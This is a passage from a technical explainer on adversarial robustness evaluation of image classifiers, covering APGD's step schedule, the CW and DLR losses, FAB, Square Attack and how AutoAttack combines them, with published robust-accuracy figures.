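pⱼ₊₁ = pⱼ + max( pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁ − 0.03, 0.06 ).

Each interval is 0.03 shorter than the one before until it reaches the minimum of 0.06. For example, p₂ is 0.22 + 0.19 = 0.41 and p₃ is 0.41 + 0.16 = 0.57. The schedule for 100 iterations follows.

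| Checkpoint | Iterations since the last one | Rises in loss needed to pass the first test | Smallest possible step afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | ε |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | ε/2 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | ε/4 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | ε/8 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | ε/16 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | ε/32 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | ε/64 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | ε/128 |

APGD halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
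2. The last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not increased since then.

The second condition catches loops that the first one misses. If the attack repeats a cycle of three small rises in the loss and one large drop that cancels them, 75% of its steps raise the loss, but the highest loss it has found stops increasing.

Whenever APGD halves the step, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because a finer search is most useful near the best candidate. In the one-dimensional example, the attack would find the error this way even without momentum. It would bounce between −1 and 1 until iteration 22, return to 0, bounce between 0 and 1 until iteration 41, return to 0 again and then reach 0.5 with its first step of that size.

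The schedule gives the attack time to explore the ball with large steps before it refines the best point it has found. With a budget of 1,000 iterations, the first checkpoint comes at iteration 220 instead of 22. Croce and Hein observed that with a larger budget, the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. They fixed all the constants in 2020, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes APGD with the same first step and the same 75% threshold.

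### How large logits hide the gradient

No step size helps if the computed gradient is zero, and with the cross-entropy loss this can happen when the logits are large. Let z₁, z₂ and so on be the logits, y the correct class and pᵢ the probability that the network gives to class i, which is e to the power zᵢ divided by the sum of all such terms. The cross-entropy is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the image works out as

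the sum, over every wrong class i, of pᵢ · gradient of (zᵢ − z_y).

Each wrong class thus pulls the image towards itself, with a weight equal to its probability.

Suppose a classifier gives four classes the logits (6, 4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The probabilities are about 87.4%, 11.8%, 0.6% and 0.2%, so the second class dominates the gradient. Multiplying the logits by 100 for every image doesn't change which one is largest, so the classifier returns the same labels and its standard and robust error stay the same. But the probability of the second class falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probabilities of all three wrong classes as 0. Every term of the gradient is then 0, the sign of 0 is 0, and the attack doesn't move the image. Exact arithmetic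 would avoid this problem, because the sign of a tiny number is as useful as the sign of a large one.

According to *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023), the gradient vanishes when the gap between the two largest logits reaches about 16.6 in half precision, 103.3 in single precision and 744.4 in double precision.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. They ran 100 iterations of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Division alone made the attack far more successful, although it doesn't change any predicted label. Such large divisors were necessary because the gap between the top two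 logits is in the thousands for most images, as Yu and Xu's histogram for the same classifier shows. A gap of 10,000 falls below the single-precision threshold only after division by about 100.

This classifier has a standard accuracy of 81.30% on the full test set. Its robust accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, so attacks seemed to barely reduce its accuracy. Under APGD with the loss described next, its robust accuracy was 41.16%.

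### The CW and DLR losses

An attack can avoid exponentials by working with the logits directly. The CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, is the largest wrong logit minus the correct one:

CW = max of zᵢ over the wrong classes − z_y.

The largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong, and for two classes it is the negative of the margin. For the logits (6, 4, 1, 0), with the first class correct, it is −2. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes it −200 and its gradient 100 times as large. Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could therefore defeat an attack in principle. An attack in the maximum norm uses only the sign of the gradient, so the logits would have to be so extreme that the number format could no longer represent the gradient.

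The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss removes the dependence on scale. Write z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ for the logits in decreasing order. Then

DLR = −( z_y − max of zᵢ over the wrong classes ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ ).

For (6, 4, 1, 0), this is −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. For (600, 400, 100, 0), it is −200/500, which is again −0.4.

The DLR loss stays the same when every logit z is replaced by az + b, where a is positive, as long as z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ differ. The order of the logits doesn't change, so the same classes appear in the formula. The numerator and denominator are both differences of two logits, so b cancels within each. Each difference is multiplied by a, which cancels in the ratio.

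For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the classifier gets the label wrong. The denominator also makes the attack concentrate on one rival class, because the loss is close to 0 when the second-highest logit is close to the correct one and the third is well below both.

The formula needs at least three classes. With only two, using z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ as the denominator would make the loss −1 at every correctly classified point, leaving no slope to follow. This limitation matters because two-class networks can also have vanishing gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in paper-ballot classifiers whose outputs were often exactly 0 and 1, and used a modified DLR loss to avoid them.

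AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which aims for one particular wrong class t:

targeted DLR = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 ).

With the second class as the target, the loss in our example is −2/5.5, or about −0.36. The new denominator is necessary because the target may be the class with the third-highest logit. With the old denominator, the loss for that class would be −(6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = −1, and it would stay at −1 as long as the order of the logits did not change. The proof above also applies to the targeted loss, which needs at least four classes.

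For each image, AutoAttack runs APGD once with the untargeted cross-entropy loss and nine times with the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations per run. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for each image, so AutoAttack targets all of them, while on ImageNet it targets nine of 999.

Targeting each class in turn can give a much lower estimate of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein compared targeted with untargeted DLR on 36 classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of them. The difference was 1 to 4 points for most classifiers, but for one the estimate fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted attack, which had nine runs per image while the untargeted attack had five. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was slightly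 stronger for six of nine classifiers.

### APGD against PGD in 2020

To test APGD, Croce and Hein ran it against PGD on 43 classifiers trained to withstand maximum-norm attacks. They used six variants of PGD, with and without momentum and with steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack ran for 100 iterations from each of five starting points. For each classifier, they compared APGD with the PGD variant that had done best, which is a demanding test because a user would not know in advance which variant to pick. APGD still found the lower robust accuracy on 32 classifiers with cross-entropy, 37 with the CW loss and 35 with the DLR loss.

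The averages over all 43 classifiers show how much this helps. The PGD column gives results for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the variant that most often did best.

| Loss | Average robust accuracy under PGD | Average robust accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Switching from PGD to APGD lowers average robust accuracy by one or two points. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR within APGD lowers it by about 5.5 points, but half of that comes from two classifiers, the one by Atzmon and colleagues and a 2020 network whose robust accuracy was 85.58% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, cross-entropy can be the stronger loss. For a well-known classifier by Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.56% with cross-entropy and 46.03% with untargeted DLR.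 The CW loss was at most 5 points better than DLR on any classifier and up to 21 points worse, so the main advantage of DLR over CW is that its worst failures are smaller.

The same experiment shows how much a fixed step can matter. These are robust accuracies under the DLR loss, with PGD run without momentum.

| Classifier | PGD, ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.98% | 60.88% | 62.41% | 60.64% |
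| Madry and colleagues | 46.49% | 46.30% | 48.13% | 46.03% |
| Wang and Zhang | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% | 40.33% |

A poor choice of step size lowers the estimated robust error by about two points for the first two classifiers and by 23 for the third. Steps of ε/10 would have ranked the third classifier first instead of last. It is also one of the few on which PGD outperforms APGD. Croce and Hein suspect that the gradients of such networks are a poor guide, and that PGD with huge steps works as a kind of informed random search.

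Doldo and colleagues dispute that APGD is the stronger attack. In their comparison with the cross-entropy loss, PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 found a lower robust accuracy than APGD on five of seven CIFAR classifiers, sometimes by more than 10 points. But their APGD figures are hard to believe. For the classifier of Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35% under APGD with five restarts, whereas Croce and Hein report 61.47%. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) reports 61.73% for APGD with cross-entropy on the same classifier. The fixed-step result of Doldo and colleagues, 62.02%, agrees with earlier measurements. Most likely something went wrong in their APGD runs, and the large gaps on three other classifiers may have the same cause. They are right that a PGD attack makes better use of its iterations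 than the PGD in the 2020 comparison if it jumps to a new random start as soon as it detects a loop, but the gain was at most about 0.3 points on their classifiers.

### Is rounding to blame when the logits are small?

Cross-entropy attacks also miss adversarial examples on networks whose logits are not large. For a classifier trained with the TRADES method, Yu and Xu found gaps of less than 10 between the top two logits, far too small to make the gradient vanish. Yet 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 55.21%, while the lowest known figure was then 53.08%.

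Yu and Xu blame rounding errors, which they say grow relative to the gradient as the image approaches the decision boundary. They divide all the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy, so that the gap is always 1. For example, the logits (6, 4, 1, 0) become (3, 2, 0.5, 0). The attack treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient. They call this the MIFPE loss. On the TRADES classifier, it lowered the robust accuracy to 53.22% in 100 iterations. On the classifier of Atzmon and colleagues, the robust accuracy was 40.06% with the MIFPE loss and 79.12% with plain cross-entropy.

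The improvement is real, but rounding is a doubtful explanation for the TRADES result. Yu and Xu repeated their PGD attack in half, single and double precision and found nearly the same robust accuracy each time. They conclude that higher precision does not fix the problem. But if rounding were the cause, double precision should have helped a lot, since it carries about nine more decimal digits than single precision.

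A likelier reason is that rescaling changes the direction of the gradient. Near the boundary, the logits might be (2.1, 2.0, 1.5, 1.2), with the first class correct. Under plain cross-entropy, the second class gets only 49% of the weight on the wrong classes, and the rest goes to classes with lower logits. Dividing by the gap of 0.1 turns the logits into (21, 20, 15, 12) and raises the second class's share to 99%. The attack then pushes towards the class closest to overtaking the correct one. This fits the earlier observation that cross-entropy can be higher at a point where three classes are almost tied than at a point where the label is wrong.

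APGD with cross-entropy can also fail when a classifier's logits are very small. Schwinn and colleagues found two classifiers with logits so close to zero that no class ever had a probability above 51%. Cross-entropy then gives all the wrong classes nearly equal weight, which would explain the failure. For one of the two, by Jin and Rinard, APGD with cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 52.34%. Rescaling the logits, with no other change, lowered it to 18.29%.

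Schwinn and colleagues built a loss called Jitter on this rescaling. It measures the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the output so that the attack tries more classes. Jitter reduced the Jin and Rinard classifier's accuracy under attack to 7.54%. It beat cross-entropy, CW and untargeted DLR on all 19 classifiers they tested, though by less than one percentage point on most of them. The targeted DLR loss in AutoAttack is often stronger still, but it needs nine runs. It reduces the accuracy of the classifier of Carmon and colleagues to 59.54%, compared with 60.08% for Jitter.

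More recent losses have brought smaller gains. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) recompute the scaling factor at every iteration to make the gradient as large as possible relative to the rounding error. With two classes, the best gap is about 1.28 instead of 1. They call the gains over the 2023 loss modest. On the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier in their table, their loss lowered robust accuracy only from 65.96% to 65.95%, while AutoAttack gives 65.87% on the same classifier. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a loss based on the margin between probabilities and reports that it outperforms all other individual attacks.

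However, better scaling can't replace targeting. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a method called MMA, robust accuracy was 47.05% under the attack with the 2025 loss and 39.76% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein had seen a similar gap on another MMA classifier, where robust accuracy was 50.26% with untargeted DLR and 41.74% with targeted DLR.

### Restarts and loss curves

Many papers still report results from plain PGD. Random restarts seem to matter little when these results are used to compare networks. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 networks by a measure based on ten-step PGD, once with one starting point and once with five. The rank correlation between the two lists was above 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. Each attack also pooled two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, so this result does not show that one start with one step size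 is enough. Even if the ranking stays the same, every robust error in it could be too low.

An attack's loss can rise smoothly and level off even when the attack is too weak. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD attacks on small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with very different robust accuracies had similar loss curves, and their gradients changed direction to a similar degree from step to step. The networks differed clearly only in how many steps it took to change the predicted label. The study covers one small architecture, but its results agree with those of Croce and Hein on larger networks, where PGD's loss levelled off below the loss that APGD reached.

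## What do the other attacks add, and what is AA+?

Both APGD attacks follow the gradient of a surrogate loss, so they can fail on a network whose gradients are a poor guide to adversarial examples. FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) instead uses gradients to estimate where the decision boundary lies. Square Attack makes random changes to the image and uses no gradients.

### FAB: finding the nearest error

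FAB looks for the nearest mislabelled point at any distance, whereas APGD looks for any mislabelled point in the ball. The image counts as a robust error if the point FAB finds is at a distance of at most ε. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) points out that a single run of FAB therefore gives a robust accuracy for every ε, whereas PGD must be rerun for each one. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and five values of ε, 100 runs of FAB per image took about 3.4 hours, and 100 runs of PGD took almost nine.

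FAB treats the network as if it were linear near the current point. For a linear classifier, the dual-norm formula gives the exact distance to the boundary with a wrong class i:

distance = (z_y − z_i) / (dual norm of the gradient of z_y − z_i).

For a neural network this is only an estimate, so FAB repeats the following steps and recomputes the estimate each time.

1. Compute the logits and their gradients at the current point, and use the formula to estimate the distance to the boundary with each wrong class.
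2. Pick the class with the nearest boundary, and replace that boundary with a flat one, as if the network were linear.
3. Find the point on the flat boundary nearest to the current point, and the one nearest to the original image. Both must have valid pixel values.
4. Move to a weighted average of these two points, and overshoot slightly so as to cross the real boundary.
5. Run the network on the new point. If the label is wrong, save the point if it is the nearest error so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original.

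The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest logit. Suppose one wrong class has a logit 1 below that of the correct class, and the gradient of that difference has a dual norm of 2. For another wrong class, the difference is 3 and the dual norm is 30. The estimated distances to the two boundaries are 0.5 and 0.1, so FAB moves toward the boundary of the class with the lower logit.

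The linear classifier from the worked example above, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0, shows how the steps fit together. The input (0.3, 0.4) has score 0.2 and label +1, and its exact distance from the boundary in the maximum norm is 0.2/3, or about 0.0667. With Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 settings, which include a 5% overshoot, FAB moves as follows.

| Move | Point | Score | Distance from the original |
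|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0 |
| First projection | (0.23, 0.47) | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Step back | (0.237, 0.463) | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Second projection | (0.233, 0.467) | −0.001 | 0.0670 |

The first projection finds an error, and the second finds a nearer one. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best error and the original by interpolation, which takes three more forward passes. In this example, interpolation finds the exact distance.

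The weights in step 4 matter when the boundary is curved. The flat approximation is most accurate near the current point, so the projection of the current point gets at least 90% of the weight. The projection of the original gets the rest, and its share shrinks as the current point approaches the boundary. Without the original's projection, the attack would still find errors, but nothing would keep them close to the original. An older attack called DeepFool omits the original's projection, and in Croce and Hein's experiments it left an average robust accuracy of 58.81% in the maximum norm, compared with 45.47% for FAB.

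FAB has no step size to tune, because the logits and the gradient determine how far it moves. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the margin is |x − 0.5| − 0.2, FAB uses the margin and slope at x = 0 to compute a distance of 0.3 to the decision boundary. It then overshoots to x = 0.315, where the classifier is wrong.

Large logits don't stop FAB either, because their scale cancels in the distance formula, as it does in the DLR loss. Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers published in 2020, whose only defence was a new training loss. Its robust accuracy was 90.2% under PGD with cross-entropy. After Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD lowered it to 12.9% with steps of ε/10 and to 2.5% with steps of ε/2. FAB lowered it to 0.3% on the original network.

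When the gradients are misleading, however, the flat boundary is in the wrong place. Croce and Hein later ran the targeted form of FAB on a network by Xiao and colleagues that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output jumps whenever the set of largest activations changes, and a gradient contains no information about jumps. FAB found no adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy stayed at the standard accuracy of 79.28%.

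### Why FAB needs a targeted form

Step 1 requires a separate gradient for every class, which for CIFAR-10 means ten gradients of 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. A full set of gradients for one image would contain about 150 million numbers, and FAB would need a new set at every iteration.

Targeted FAB fixes one wrong class in advance and uses only the boundary between that class and the correct one, so it needs one gradient per iteration regardless of the number of classes. AutoAttack runs it nine times per image, with the same targets as targeted APGD. The target only guides the search, and any wrong label counts as a success.

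On CIFAR-10, targeted FAB is also usually stronger than untargeted FAB. In Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation, it left a lower robust accuracy on 29 of 32 classifiers, though the difference was mostly less than one percentage point and targeted FAB again had more runs per image. On MNIST, untargeted FAB was stronger on eight of nine classifiers.

### Square Attack: random patches

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, one of the simplest optimisation methods. It makes a random change, keeps it if the result improves, and otherwise discards it. The attack needs only the classifier's scores, and testing each change takes one query (one forward pass).

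In the maximum norm the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Within each stripe it shifts each colour channel up or down by the full ε, at random. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a square patch at a random position.
2. For each colour channel, choose at random whether to add 2ε to every value in the patch or subtract 2ε from it, and project the result back into the ball.
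3. Run the classifier and compute the margin, which is the correct logit minus the highest wrong one.
4. Keep the change if the margin is lower than before. Stop as soon as the label is wrong.

Because of the projection in step 2, each patch sets all of its values in a channel to the top of their permitted range or all of them to the bottom. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original, ε is 8, and the current value is 108. Adding 16 gives 124, which the projection returns to 108, the top of the range. Subtracting 16 gives 92, the bottom of the range.

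The patches shrink during the search, much as APGD's steps do. AutoAttack starts with patches that cover 80% of the image and follows the schedule that Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for 10,000 queries, but stops after 5,000. The table below shows the schedule for a CIFAR-10 image. Its last column is the number of possible patch positions times the eight ways of setting the patch's three colour channels.

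| From query | Share of the image | Side of the patch | Possible patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 29 pixels | 128 |
| 10 | 40% | 20 pixels | 1,352 |
| 50 | 20% | 14 pixels | 2,888 |
| 200 | 10% | 10 pixels | 4,232 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 7 pixels | 5,408 |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 5 pixels | 6,272 |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 4 pixels | 6,728 |

After the first few queries, Square Attack tries only a fraction of the possible patches at each size, so a larger budget can reduce robust accuracy much further. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, it reduced robust accuracy to 20.44% with one run of 5,000 queries, and to 8.0% on 500 images with ten runs of 10,000 queries.

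Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because convolutional networks process images with small square filters. They also observed that networks are particularly sensitive to patches that shift a whole colour channel in one direction. For smooth functions, they prove that a variant of the attack's random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero. The proof doesn't cover the attack itself, because its square patches don't meet one of the proof's conditions. The main evidence for the design is that, on ImageNet classifiers, the attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind.

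In the Euclidean norm, all changes share a single budget, so the attack can't change one patch independently of the others. It therefore picks two windows at random, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget for a stronger perturbation in the other.

Neither vanishing gradients nor rescaled logits affect Square Attack, since a margin that falls still falls after multiplication by 100. But in the maximum norm it tries only the corners of the ball, except where pixel values are near the limits of their range. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that successful perturbations usually lie at corners, but in the one-dimensional example the errors lie between the corners, so Square Attack would never find them. The attack also has nothing to guide its search when the scores don't change at all from one patch to the next.

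On most CIFAR-10 classifiers, Square Attack is clearly weaker than the gradient-based attacks. For example, it leaves the classifier of Carmon and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 66.63%, while targeted APGD leaves it with 59.54%. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of the nine classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, by 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points. On the ninth, Square Attack and targeted APGD both reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

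### How AutoAttack combines the four attacks

AutoAttack first runs the classifier on every unaltered image and counts the misclassified ones as errors. It then runs APGD with cross-entropy on the rest. After each attack, it checks the classifier's label for every altered image, counts each success as an error, and passes only the remaining images to the next attack. Targeted APGD comes second, targeted FAB third and Square Attack last. So an image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

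If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same image, the order of the attacks doesn't affect the result, apart from variation due to the attacks' random choices. The order does affect the running time, because an image needs no further computation once the first attack succeeds on it.

AutoAttack uses the same budgets for every classifier. APGD and FAB have 100 iterations per run, the targeted attacks try nine target classes, and Square Attack has 5,000 queries. An APGD iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and a FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass. An image on which every attack fails takes about 200 passes for APGD with cross-entropy, 1,800 for targeted APGD, 2,727 for targeted FAB, and 5,000 for Square Attack, which is more than half of the total.

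Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately on the whole test set, which shows how much the combination adds. They tested, among others, the second of two CIFAR-10 classifiers by Wang and Zhang (2019). This classifier has a standard accuracy of 92.82%.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Images that resist, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 69.62% | 6,962 |
| Targeted APGD | 29.73% | 2,973 |
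| Targeted FAB | 29.10% | 2,910 |
| Square Attack | 66.77% | 6,677 |
| All four combined | 26.93% | 2,693 |

FAB is the strongest single attack here, but it misses 217 images on which at least one other attack succeeds, and targeted APGD misses 280. The estimated robust error is 73.07% with the ensemble and would have been 30.38% with only cross-entropy APGD.

On many classifiers, the attacks succeed on almost the same images. For the classifier of Carmon and colleagues, the ensemble finds only one more error in 10,000 images than targeted APGD alone, so the other attacks mainly guard against targeted APGD failing. Across the 49 non-random classifiers in the 2020 evaluation, the furthest an attack fell behind the best of the four was about 12 points for targeted APGD, 59 for FAB and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein give 70 points for Square Attack, but the gap is 89 on one classifier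 in their appendix. Targeted APGD is the most dependable of the four. Its 12-point gap occurred on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square Attack did best.

### The versions of AutoAttack

The introduction to Croce and Hein's 2020 paper mentions AutoAttack+ (AA+), a version that needs slightly more computation, but the paper describes only the standard ensemble. The documentation of the code, *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), lists the contents of AA+ and two other versions. Users select AA+ with the setting "plus" and the other two with "standard" and "rand".

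| Attack | standard | plus (AA+) | rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 1 run | 5 runs | 1 run, averaged gradients |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | not included | 5 runs | 1 run, averaged gradients |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 9 targets | 9 targets | not included |
| FAB, untargeted | not included | 5 runs | not included |
| FAB, targeted | 9 targets | 9 targets | not included |
| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 queries | not included |

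(The documentation gives "5 restarts" where the table has five runs, and "no restarts" where it has one.)

AA+ mixes targeted and untargeted attacks because the standard ensemble changed after the paper first appeared in March 2020. In August 2020, Croce and Hein replaced the ensemble's untargeted DLR and FAB attacks with targeted ones, to handle datasets with many classes and to make the evaluation faster and more accurate. They released the revised paper the same month. AA+ combines the four attacks of the original ensemble with the two targeted attacks from the revision. A robust accuracy published under the name "AutoAttack" between March and August 2020 may therefore come from the older, untargeted ensemble.

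By the pass counts above, AA+ needs about 13,000 passes for an image that resists every attack, compared with about 9,700 for the standard version. The real difference is larger because untargeted FAB computes a gradient for every class, which also makes AA+ impractical on ImageNet. AA+ also runs its untargeted attacks and Square Attack before the targeted ones, so it uses thousands of queries on images for which targeted APGD might have found an adversarial example sooner.

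AA+ includes every attack in the standard version with at least the same budget, so its estimate of the robust error can't be lower than the standard version's, except by chance. It is probably not much higher either. On MNIST, untargeted attacks tend to beat targeted ones, but Square Attack, which the standard version already includes, is usually stronger than both. On CIFAR-10, untargeted FAB did better than targeted FAB on only one of the 32 classifiers.

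The "rand" version is for classifiers with random components, which can give the same image different labels on different runs. At each step, APGD averages 20 gradients computed at the same point, a technique called Expectation over Transformation (EoT). FAB would be of little use here because its points lie right at the decision boundary, where a small random variation is enough to restore the correct label. In their paper, Croce and Hein also ran a modified Square Attack on some random classifiers, but the "rand" version doesn't include it.

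Most papers that report an AutoAttack result without further detail probably ran the standard version. Croce and Hein used it for their own leaderboards, and RobustBench, the public ranking of robust classifiers, has used it as its standard evaluation since October 2020. Some results tables use the label "AutoAttack + MultiTargeted", which is easily confused with AA+. This label refers to AutoAttack combined with a separate attack named MultiTargeted, which is not part of AA+.

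### What each attack contributes on recent classifiers

The 2020 evaluation included many defences that turned out to be weak. *Less Is More?*, a study by Melis, Scionis and colleagues presented in 2025, measured what each stage of the standard version adds against newer classifiers. It used 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and four classifiers. Three are strong adversarially trained networks: a large convolutional network (WideResNet-28-10), a small one (PreActResNet-18) and a vision transformer (XCiT-L12). The fourth, built with the method of Xiao and colleagues, has masked gradients.

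The next table gives the share of images that the classifier mislabels after each stage, at ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. Melis and colleagues call this share the attack success rate. It includes images that the classifier mislabels without any attack, so it is the estimated robust error.

| After | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
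| Targeted APGD | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| Targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |

On the three strong networks, FAB and Square Attack together found one additional error, which was for the transformer. In the Euclidean norm with ε = 0.5, they found none. On the network with masked gradients, FAB again found no additional errors, but Square Attack raised the estimated robust error by almost ten percentage points.

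The last two attacks take up most of the time. For the WideResNet, the average number of passes per image was 196 after the first stage, 1,440 after the second, 3,290 after the third and 6,683 after the fourth. The full sequence took 41 minutes on one graphics card, of which the first two stages took nine. These counts fit the fixed budgets. FAB ran on 67.8% of the images at 2,727 passes each, which should add 1,849 passes to the average, and the measured increase was 1,850. The counts for the masked network don't fit as well. If 13.7% of its images had survived all 5,000 queries, they alone would have raised the average by 685 passes, but it rose by only 556, so the network's error rates are best treated as approximate.

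Melis and colleagues also switched random starting points and EoT on and off. On the three strong networks, the final result changed by at most 0.2 points, in no consistent direction. The standard version doesn't use EoT.

They conclude that the two APGD attacks are enough for ordinary robust classifiers, and that the full ensemble is worth the extra computation when someone suspects masked gradients. Their measurements support this for networks like the three they tested. FAB's zero doesn't show that it is weak, because it runs third and gets credit only for images that both APGD attacks missed. On its own, it left the classifier of Carmon and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 60.12%, less than a percentage point above the figure for targeted APGD.

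The four networks also don't cover the cases in which FAB and Square Attack mattered most in 2020. None resembles the classifiers by Wang and Zhang, on which FAB was the strongest attack, and none is an MNIST classifier. On some MNIST networks, leaving out Square Attack would have raised the estimated robust accuracy by several points. With 1,000 images, the experiment also can't reliably detect contributions much smaller than 0.1 points.

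It is harder to know when to suspect masked gradients. On the masked network, the two APGD attacks gave a robust error of 76.7%, and a user could not tell from that figure alone that it was about ten points too low. Square Attack revealed the gap, so a user who skips it needs another way to check whether the gradients can be trusted.

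## What is the evidence that AutoAttack comes close to the true robust error?

AutoAttack counts only the errors it finds, so its estimate of the robust error is too low by the share of vulnerable images it misses. Calling it reliable means claiming that this share is small for every classifier of a stated kind, using the same settings for all of them.

The claim that AutoAttack comes close to the true robust error must specify a kind of classifier, because no fixed attack works on all of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020) broke thirteen published defences and found that no single strategy would have broken them all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (*RobustBench*, 2021) therefore admit a classifier to their leaderboard of the same name only if its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero, it always gives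 the same output for the same image, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying. They consider AutoAttack accurate for most, though not all, classifiers that meet these conditions.

How close the estimate needs to be to the true robust error depends on what it is used for. In April 2026, the five highest-ranked CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench at ε = 8/255 had robust accuracies of 73.71%, 73.10%, 71.59%, 71.07% and 70.69%. An attack that misses adversarial examples for 0.1% of the images can't put these five in the wrong order, but one that misses them for 1% of the images on some classifiers and for none on the others can. Any error also carries over to the many other studies that use these estimates. *VanillaBench* (2026), for instance, takes the robust accuracies of 186 classifiers from the leaderboard.

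### The 49 classifiers of 2020

Croce and Hein's original evidence is a re-evaluation of 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers on defences. They ran the standard ensemble on each classifier with the same settings and compared the robust accuracy with the figure reported in the original paper. AutoAttack gave a lower figure for 48 of the 49. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for 8. The median drop, calculated from their tables, was 3.9 points.

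The one exception is a CIFAR-10 classifier by Qin and colleagues, who had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack. They had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. For an image that is never misclassified, their attack takes 72,000 passes through the network, while AutoAttack takes fewer than 10,000.

Drops of a few tenths of a point may not come from the attack, because some papers had measured robust accuracy on only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the networks themselves. Neither explains drops of 10 or 30 points. The sample also leaves out defences whose authors did not reply or could not supply a model.

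But a drop of 30 points shows how bad the published evaluation was, not how much AutoAttack still missed. Many of the published evaluations were very weak. Square Attack alone beat 17 of them, including all nine on MNIST, and APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat 21.

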